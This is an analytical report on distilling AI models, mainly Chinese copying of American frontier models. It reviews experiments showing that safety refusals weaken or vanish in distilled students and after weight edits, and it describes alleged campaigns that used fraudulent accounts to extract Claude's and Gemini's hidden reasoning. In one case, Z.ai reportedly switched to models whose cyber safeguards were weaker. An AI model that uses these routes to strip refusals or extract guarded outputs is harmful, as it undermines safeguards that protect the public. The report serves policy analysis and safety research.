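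A more capable teacher model can even be less effective at training a student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers with up to 4 billion parameters and found that the most capable was the least effective. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a teacher should reason similarly to the student and also have knowledge that is new to the student. The length of the teacher's reasoning matters too. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers were equally accurate, but the student of the one that reasoned more briefly scored 56.9 percent, against 59.0 percent for the other's student.

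These mismatches are unlikely to protect a frontier model from a well-funded copier. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters and found that when one teacher is much better than the other, its advantage usually outweighs any mismatch. The exceptions were mostly on tasks where distillation hardly worked with either teacher. A frontier model would usually be much better than any alternative teacher, and a government could choose a student many times larger than those tested.

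### Skills transfer more easily than facts

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated skills from facts by using invented examples of each. The facts were 25 tables of random digits, which a model could learn only by memorising them. The skill was doing calculations with several branches, where the model must hold one result while it computes another. The student models had 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. They knew 20 of the tables but could only do calculations without branches.

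After on-policy distillation from a teacher with the skill, the students solved 79 percent of branching calculations of a kind not included in training, while a control group solved under 1 percent. Students of a teacher that could recall the five missing tables correctly answered only 13 percent of simple questions about them. Results were similar in a test with real material. One student's score on competition mathematics rose from 17.4 to 23.9 percent, while another's score on facts from 2026 fell from 11.3 to 9.6 percent, although its teacher scored 84.6 percent.

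The loss function explains most of this. Suppose the correct digit is 8, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.001 because it is almost sure the digit is 0. Reverse KL weights each error by the student's own probability, so the missing 8 hardly counts. Forward KL reverses the roles:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)].

Forward KL weights errors by the teacher's probability. With these numbers, and the rest of the probability on 0 in both models, it pushes the student towards 8 about a hundred times as hard. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the missing facts rose from 11 to 54 percent in one student and from 33 to 94 percent in another.

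Plain imitation behaves like forward KL because, when the engineer samples the answers from the teacher, the average loss equals KL(p ‖ q) plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. A distiller who sees only text can therefore transfer only the facts that appear in the collected answers. This also explains why imitation of a single factual test worked in 2023 while general conversations taught the students so little. A student that has learned to handle branching calculations can apply the skill to new ones, but it has to see each random fact separately.

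Rare facts are especially hard to distill from a teacher model. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines a student model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens of text. By then the student could recall 67 percent of the facts on which the teacher's predictions were most certain, but only 5 percent of those on which they were least certain. For the facts the student had yet to learn, the teacher's uncertain predictions were less useful for training than ordinary text. Distillation therefore improved the student's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts. Using the teacher only where its predictions were confident, and ordinary text elsewhere, kept nearly all the factual learning and still improved reasoning by 71 percent over training on text alone.

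A government can therefore expect copying to help more with building a model for a particular multi-step job than with building a broadly knowledgeable one, which depends mainly on having a good base model. Finding and exploiting software flaws looks like such a job, because it has many steps and software can check the result, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

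A student model trained only to imitate its teacher usually performs worse than the teacher. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), summarising earlier research, describes the teacher's performance as a ceiling. Reinforcement learning can take the student past that ceiling because it rewards solving the problem rather than resembling the teacher.

The chip company Nvidia has published the most useful measurements. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528. They then applied reinforcement learning to one subject at a time, including mathematics, competitive programming and software repair.

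| Test | Student after imitation (%) | Student after reinforcement learning (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 76.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

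After imitation, the student scored below the teacher on all of these tests. Reinforcement learning then raised its score above the teacher's in competitive programming, where software can check each answer, even though the teacher was almost fifty times larger. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the student's scores for science and broad knowledge. Its software repair score rose by almost nine points but remained far below the teacher's.

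A bigger base model can narrow the remaining gap. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia trained a 253-billion-parameter student derived from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, again with DeepSeek-R1 among its teachers. Imitation brought the student close to R1. Reinforcement learning then took it past R1 and substantially raised its score on GPQA Diamond, the science test on which the smaller student gained almost nothing. The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the result is consistent with the larger model already having more scientific knowledge to reason with.

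Later training can also improve a model substantially without a new base model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and raised its score on the 2024 AIME by 14.5 points. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation in a 30-billion-parameter model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. That model also beat an earlier Nvidia model on nearly every test, although both came from the same pretrained model.

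Imitation alone can improve a student model only up to a limit, but a developer can exceed that limit in areas where it has plenty of problems with checkable answers and enough chips for reinforcement learning. In the earlier cost estimate, reinforcement learning took about four times as many chip-hours as pretraining the student.

### What small students can show about a national effort

Small experiments are good at isolating causes. Tang and Yang could control exactly which facts each model had seen, which nobody could do with a frontier model trained on much of the internet. Their findings about loss functions probably hold at larger scale, since the mathematics doesn't depend on size, but the scores may not. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) left even a test with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student to future work because of limited computing power.

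In some respects these experiments probably understate what a government could do, because it could start from a much stronger base model and collect far more data. In Nvidia's work on *Llama-Nemotron*, coding scores kept improving as the number of examples grew from 25,000 to 736,000, with no sign of levelling off. Many academic experiments use tens of thousands of examples, while alleged copying campaigns have collected millions of exchanges.

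In other respects, the experiments make copying look easier than it would be with a restricted frontier model. Nvidia's students learned from DeepSeek models that show their full reasoning and whose weights anyone can download. A restricted frontier model may hide its reasoning, and its provider may block suspicious accounts or alter the outputs to make them less useful for training. Outscoring a 2025 DeepSeek model at programming contests also falls far short of matching the best model of late 2026. Most of the tests are short problems with one correct answer, whereas frontier models now work for hours on tasks where an early error can ruin the result. The test closest to such work is software repair, where the 14-billion-parameter student scored 14 points below its teacher.

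A more direct test would train two copies of a strong base model with the same number of chips, give only one of them a frontier model's answers, and compare the two on long tasks. None of these experiments did that, so they cannot settle how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The Straits Times reports that a US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

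## Experiments on whether safeguards carry over to the copy

A student model may learn its teacher's skills without learning when to refuse. Anthropic expects distilled copies to lack the teacher's safeguards, and in a White House memorandum Kratsios accuses foreign actors of removing them on purpose. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also said distillation can strip away guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

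Researchers have tested only part of this. Their experiments measure whether a student refuses harmful requests, so they can't settle the point about neutrality, and no experiment can show what a foreign laboratory intends. Most of the experiments report the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, called the harmful-answer rate here. The students are small, with at most 14 billion parameters in the main experiments.

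### Training on harmless answers

In one medical experiment, the copy gave harmful answers more often than the model it was copied from. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model with safety training. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the answers, none of which were refusals. The copy cost about $12 to make. It gave harmful answers to 86 percent of 50 harmful medical requests, compared with 66 percent for Meditron and 46 percent for Llama before the training. On 5,000 machine-written requests, the rates were 65 percent for the copy, 49 percent for Meditron and 48 percent for Llama before the training.

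This experiment is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it looks, because it mainly shows that training without refusals made a permissive model more permissive. The teacher, Meditron, gave harmful answers to most of the 50 requests, so it had poor safeguards to pass on. The original Llama model already gave substantive answers to 78 percent of them, so it had few refusals to lose. Meditron's figures are also hard to reconcile, since it gave substantive answers to only 14 percent of the requests, yet an automatic classifier marked 66 percent of its responses as unsafe. The student was also a poor copy, because on one measure of similarity its answers were further from Meditron's than the original Llama's were.

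*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* is a better test, because both the students and the teachers had thorough safety training. The students were Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and each learned from a larger model in its own family on 15,000 harmless instructions. On one standard benchmark of harmful requests, the Llama student's rate of harmful answers rose from 12 to 40 percent and the Qwen student's from 18 to 31 percent. On another benchmark, the Gemma student's rate rose from 16 to 51 percent.

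Those students were trained on examples in the conversation format that chat products use. When the researchers presented the same examples as plain text, the rates were 30 percent for Llama, 18 percent for Qwen and 19 percent for Gemma, so two of the three students kept nearly all their safety, but the plain-text students improved less at following instructions.

The researchers also trained the students on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher. In the conversation format, this brought the rates to 23 percent for Llama, 32 percent for Qwen and 53 percent for Gemma. For two of the three models, ordinary training weakened refusals as much as distillation did. A laboratory's model could therefore lose refusals in the same way even if the laboratory never used an American model.

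Sometimes the copy is almost as safe as the original. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter students on harmless answers from teachers of the same family. The Llama student's harmful-answer rate was 2 percent, compared with 1 percent for its teacher, and the Qwen student's was 6 percent, compared with 4 percent. The training probably changed little because the students had safety training of their own and each saw at most 1,000 examples, written by a closely related model.

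### Why refusals weaken

The loss function from the coffee-bean riddle explains much of this. Suppose a student model asked for malware would begin its reply with "I can't help" with a probability of 0.95, an invented figure. If the training data contains no such requests, the loss doesn't penalize a drop in that probability, while every example trains the student to start with an answer. The same weights handle both kinds of request, so a change that makes the model better at answering homework questions can also make it more likely to answer the malware request. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that new training overwrites what a model learned before.

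The three campaigns that Anthropic described probably collected few refusals, because they targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. A distiller who wants worked solutions would also have no use for any refusals it did collect.

A model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers trained models on harmful examples until the models complied with nearly every request. They then applied a simple classifier to the models' internal activity on 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests. The classifier could still tell the two groups apart, but the difference no longer led to a refusal.

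Refusal may be easy to damage because of how developers train it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models. The goal was refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability, and could still be corrected with small edits. No method met all three criteria.

### Training on the teacher's refusals

Including refusals in the training data does not necessarily make a copy safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three student models were trained on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave harmful answers only 3.1 percent of the time, but all three students gave them more often after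 the training than before, although the increase for Llama was not statistically significant.

| Student | Before (%) | After training on all replies (%) | After training on plain refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The last column shows what went wrong. Another model sorted o1-mini's replies and classed 57 percent as plain refusals and 33 percent as borderline, such as careful discussions of controversial history or an unsafe role-play. The borderline replies were safe but engaged with the request. Student models that imitated them seem to have learned to engage without learning the limits. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline replies, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start.

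The improvement came with lower scores on school mathematics, which fell from 70 to 61 percent for Llama and from 92 to 88 percent for Qwen. Gemma was still less safe than before any training. Student models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe when trained on all the replies, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest models.

Some developers copy the teacher's reasoning about safety as well as its refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained this way became safer to differing degrees, and that a larger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a method meant to restore a model's lost refusals while keeping the skills it has since learned. The original, safety-trained version acts as the teacher on harmful prompts, and the damaged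 version acts as the teacher on the newly learned tasks.

Refusals can therefore carry over, but the developer has to collect them, choose which ones to use and test the result.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data in which nobody can see them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. König and colleagues measured it by weakening their teachers' refusals in steps and training students on those teachers' answers to harmless prompts. They compared each student with a control student, which had learned from the intact teacher:

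transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's rate − intact teacher's rate).

The most weakened Qwen teacher had a harmful-answer rate of 92 percent and its student reached 60 percent, so the ratio is (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 0.61. The ratio for Llama was 0.32. The Llama students stayed at 5 percent or below when the teacher's rate was 45 percent or lower, and became much less safe only when the teacher's safeguards had almost completely failed.

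*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect in agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points in one setting and 20 in another, even though the researchers had filtered the training data. Results varied a lot between training runs. The student did about as well as before on general tests, so a developer who checked only its abilities would have missed the change.

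König and colleagues caution that subliminal learning may not occur when student and teacher come from different base models. A Chinese laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers is using a different base model, so it probably gets neither hidden flaws nor hidden safeguards from Claude. Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern inside a single organisation. If a government kept an unguarded model for its intelligence service and distilled a smaller one from it for hospitals, the smaller model could be less safe than expected from its training data.

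### Safety built in during pretraining

Ordinary safety training comes late and uses comparatively little data, which may be why later training easily undoes it. Some researchers have tried starting earlier. The developers of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrote moderately unsafe web pages to give them a safer context and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can Native Safety Travel?* whether distillation could pass SafeLM's safety on to other models.

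The main student was an ordinary model of the same size. All the models compared received the same later safety training. The researchers then trained each one on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and measured its average rate of harmful answers on four tests before and after the mathematics training.

| Model | Before mathematics training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with safety from pretraining | 0.16 | 0.80 |
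| Ordinary model, no teacher | 2.58 | 14.16 |
| Student trained on SafeLM's own answers | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| Student corrected by SafeLM on the student's answers | 0.16 | 5.16 |

Before the mathematics training, the two student models looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, the one that had been trained to imitate SafeLM's answers was no safer than a model trained without a teacher. A copy can therefore pass a safety test at release but lose its refusals in the next round of training.

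The student in the last row learned by on-policy distillation, the only method in this study that made refusals persist. It requires the teacher's token probabilities, so someone distilling through an API that returns only text could copy refusals but could not use this method.

Safety also transferred less well between model families. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student gave harmful answers 11.9 percent of the time after mathematics training, compared with 16.7 percent with ordinary safety training alone. Shang and colleagues used only one teacher, a weak model that averaged 27 percent on general ability tests, while the student of the same size averaged 48 percent. It is unknown whether safety could transfer this way from a frontier model.

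### What a refusing teacher withholds

Safeguards can also limit what a student learns. A distiller who asks a model for dangerous virology and gets a refusal has no virology to train the student on. Plain imitation transfers only the facts that appear in the collected answers, so a teacher's refusals leave gaps in the student's knowledge even if the student never learns to refuse. Those gaps may protect the public in fields that depend on rare facts. More than half of the replies that Zhang and colleagues collected were plain refusals, which gives some idea of what a distiller would get back.

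This works less well for cyberattacks. Much of what a hacking model needs is skill at programming and using tools, and a distiller can collect examples of both by asking for help with ordinary software. The student may also know dangerous facts from its own pretraining. Refusals sometimes fail, too. Kratsios implies this in his memorandum when he accuses foreign actors of jailbreaking American models, which means using specially written prompts to get around their refusals.

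Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* that a weaker model could gain from a stronger model even when the stronger model refused a harmful task. Refusals probably still make copying slower and less complete in the most dangerous fields. The size of this effect is uncertain because none of these distillation experiments compared students of a refusing teacher with students of the same teacher without refusals.

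### How long safeguards last in held weights

Further training for an unrelated purpose may do only limited damage to a model's refusals. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the model with ordinary safety training still avoided giving harmful answers about 86 percent of the time after further training on mathematics.

Deliberate removal reduces refusals far more. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that a model with 320 billion parameters refused 92 to 100 percent of harmful requests on six of seven tests before researchers altered its weights, and 8 to 48 percent on all seven afterwards. The model is more than twenty times the size of the largest student models in the distillation experiments, but its size evidently did not prevent the drop.

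Safety from pretraining lasts longer. SafeLM's harmful-answer rate on a separate test rose to 23 percent when a fifth of the later training data was harmful, and to 41 percent when two fifths was. With one fifth harmful data, the student that had learned from SafeLM was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training.

Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data works differently, because the model never learns it and so has less to reveal. Shang and colleagues tested a model called Deep Ignorance, whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining text. On a four-option multiple-choice test of such knowledge, it scored 24.6 percent before training on school mathematics and 25.2 percent after, both about what guessing would give. The researchers compared it with a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.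 That model's score rose from 28.1 percent to 36.3 percent after the same mathematics training, so much of the knowledge had apparently remained in its weights.

Filtering also limits copying, because distillation can't transfer knowledge that the teacher model lacks. But teaching a model mathematics is a weak test of filtering. A government with its own biologists could retrain a filtered model on the missing literature, and this experiment doesn't show how much effort that would take.

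### Why the developer's choice matters more

Anthropic's claim is broadly right about a developer who copies a model's skills and ignores safety. But that developer would have much the same problem without Anthropic's model, because ordinary training also weakens refusals.

A state, or a laboratory working for one, can choose whether its model refuses harmful requests. Training it to refuse takes little extra data. Zhang and colleagues' whole set of harmful prompts was equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. The developer can also leave refusals out, or remove any that the student inherited. Inheritance therefore makes a lasting difference mainly when the developer doesn't care either way or doesn't test.

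Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to add a restriction that Claude didn't have. Testing the models developers release, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is an easier way to learn how they choose to handle dangerous requests than experimenting on small student models.

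## Copying campaigns reported by companies and US agencies

Nearly all the public evidence on how much Chinese companies have copied American AI models comes from the American companies that own those models and, since April 2026, from the US government. Experiments on small models can't show the extent of this copying.

### The February disclosures

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. The Taipei Times (2026) reported, from a copy seen by Bloomberg, that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and of using their models' outputs to train the successor to R1. OpenAI based the accusation on accounts it linked to DeepSeek employees. According to passages quoted by The News International, these employees were developing ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and had written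 code to collect outputs automatically. The quoted passages don't include how much output was collected.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. It says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the full reasoning. Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such campaigns, without naming any. It also reported that none of the state hacking groups it tracks had attacked its frontier models directly during 2025.

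Others have since cited Google's report for more than it contains. In April, Mahmood (2026) cited the Google tracker in telling the House committee that all the major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. But Google's February account of copying doesn't mention China.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with the first detailed counts. It accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and the model's answer). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, less than one percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. MiniMax sought examples of coding and using software tools. Moonshot also collected examples of data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and later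 tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers.

Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions but described stronger evidence for some than for others. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and it matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on request data, technical infrastructure and the timing of the traffic, which matched the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that run large pools of accounts under false identities.

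### Alibaba and the September report

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, shortly before a hearing on AI. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to carry out more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reported that Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Anthropic also told the senators that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

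The numbers grew again in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which accuses seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It gives no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. The table shows all of Anthropic's figures, with daily averages calculated from the periods it gave.

| Company | Disclosed in | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
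|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot AI | February | not given | over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | not given | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
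| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two counts of Alibaba's exchanges overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together. If Alibaba's traffic was steady up to 5 June, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges came before that date, and the rest averaged 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba sent far more requests after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic.

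Alibaba mainly collected Claude's reasoning on software engineering, long tasks and kernels (the low-level programs that make AI models run efficiently on chips). Anthropic says these transcripts helped train three successive versions of Qwen. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant to build its own training systems, a use that helps a laboratory even if it never trains on Claude's answers.

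Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own model's, and saving exchanges for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days. If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service at the time may have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

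The Z.ai case comes closest to the danger that access rules are meant to prevent. Before releasing its model GLM 5.3, Z.ai built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and collected an American model's solutions to them. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to another American laboratory's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic is reporting its own product's success, but it is also admitting that one of its other models had weaker safeguards.

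The remaining companies used less direct methods. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic again claims high confidence in its attributions and describes several companies' data pipelines in detail, but it has not published the request logs.

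### The agencies' advisory and its dates

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if the agencies are right that the government likely knew about these company campaigns, that doesn't show it ordered any of them.

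Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. This may not be independent confirmation, because the agencies may be relying partly on what Anthropic and other companies told them. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list source models and abilities without explaining how they know. Some details are specific enough to suggest a source beyond traffic counts. For example, the agencies say that DeepSeek collected answers to improve its models at legal work and creative writing, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

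Other details can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Three of the twelve came out after mid-2025: Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a third model on the list were available. The third is "GPT-4 Mini", which may mean GPT-4o mini. The oldest Claude model listed, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, after both DeepSeek releases.

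DeepSeek's habit of reusing names may explain some of this. It updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 that August and V3.2 later in the year. GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2, in which case the agencies named the right models but gave the wrong period. MiniMax's M2 presents a similar problem, because the agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among its sources, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. They may have meant the M2.1 update in December.

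Such mistakes weaken the advisory as evidence about the original R1, the model that made people ask whether DeepSeek had copied American work, but they don't show that the copying never happened. The agencies' list of illicit sources for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence, and the agencies don't explain why it is on the list.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it excludes the cost of the copied data. But buying that data would add little to the total. Ten billion tokens would cost $250,000 at the $25 per million tokens assumed earlier for a frontier model.

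### What an exchange count measures

These counts don't measure how much a student model gained, because one exchange can be a single grade or a worked solution thousands of words long. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 6.5 billion tokens at 500 tokens each, or 260 billion at 20,000 each. A coding tool may also send dozens of requests for one task, so millions of exchanges may cover far fewer problems.

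Not every exchange becomes training data. Google says it protected the full reasoning in the campaign it described, so the people behind those 100,000 prompts may have got little of what they wanted. Anthropic says it rejected the vast majority of more than 12,000 requests in which a laboratory tested different ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most of the exchanges Anthropic counted for Z.ai over ten days in June were used to clean up material that Z.ai had already collected. Moonshot forwarded requests to serve paying customers, and it saved at least some of those exchanges.

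The counts can also be too low, because they leave out accounts that Anthropic never identified and transcripts that laboratories bought from others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, though far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million, could still have mattered, because researchers have substantially improved strong base models with between 1,000 and 17,000 reasoning examples. Using Claude as a grader may also have helped DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure that benefit. The counts are better evidence of effort than of benefit, and a company is unlikely to send 1.6 million requests a day through false accounts if it thinks the answers are useless.

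Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation considerably improved student models' coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or how strong the students were to begin with. The claim about dangerous abilities fits published experiments better for hacking than for biology, where a student also needs specific facts.

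### Interests behind the figures

The companies that supply the counts also stand to benefit from them. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for chip controls. Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) connects Anthropic's appeal for government help with its plans to sell shares to the public, since investors will want to know whether Chinese rivals can copy its lead. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero.

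Publishing these figures also embarrasses Anthropic, which has admitted that one customer base it doesn't serve sent it well over a hundred million requests in three months, and that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning worked. A company about to sell shares would have reason to play that down, so commercial interest is more likely to bias Anthropic's claims about the effects of copying than to have led it to invent the traffic. Online services routinely count requests and link accounts, but only the copier knows how much its own model improved as a result.

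According to a summary in bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard training method together with the abuse of accounts. The Chinese companies are accused of using false identities, breaking terms of service and trying to extract hidden reasoning, all of which would be breaches even if the resulting data were worthless.

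### The Chinese replies

The accused companies have said little, but the Chinese government has responded for the industry. DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about Anthropic's letter. China's embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and its foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

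China's commerce ministry gave the fullest answer on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The spokesperson also said that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies.

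The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary and that the agencies published little evidence. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because Chinese laboratories that publish their weights generally let others build on them, whereas Anthropic forbids this use of Claude and doesn't sell it in China. The ministry also doesn't address the most specific claims, such as that accounts were traced to individual researchers or that customers' requests were forwarded to Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek could contest those claims with their own records, but neither appears to have published any.

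### Where Kimi K3 came from

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and presented it as a competitor to Claude Fable 5. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model that powerful until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). In the September advisory, the US agencies said Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

Fable 5's answers could have shaped K3's later training but hardly its base model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had at most six and a half weeks before K3 came out. For part of that time Fable 5 was also under the US restriction, which began on 12 June according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). A few weeks are enough to collect a useful set of answers and train on them, but not to plan and pretrain a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot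 must have done most of that work before Fable 5 existed.

Anthropic's report gives the agencies' claim little support. Anthropic says only one of the distillation cases it describes involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only company it names as targeting Fable is Z.ai, which gave up. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models. The agencies may have other evidence, and Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from resellers or used accounts that Anthropic never linked to it. But Anthropic had strong reason to mention a large theft of Fable's answers if it had found one.

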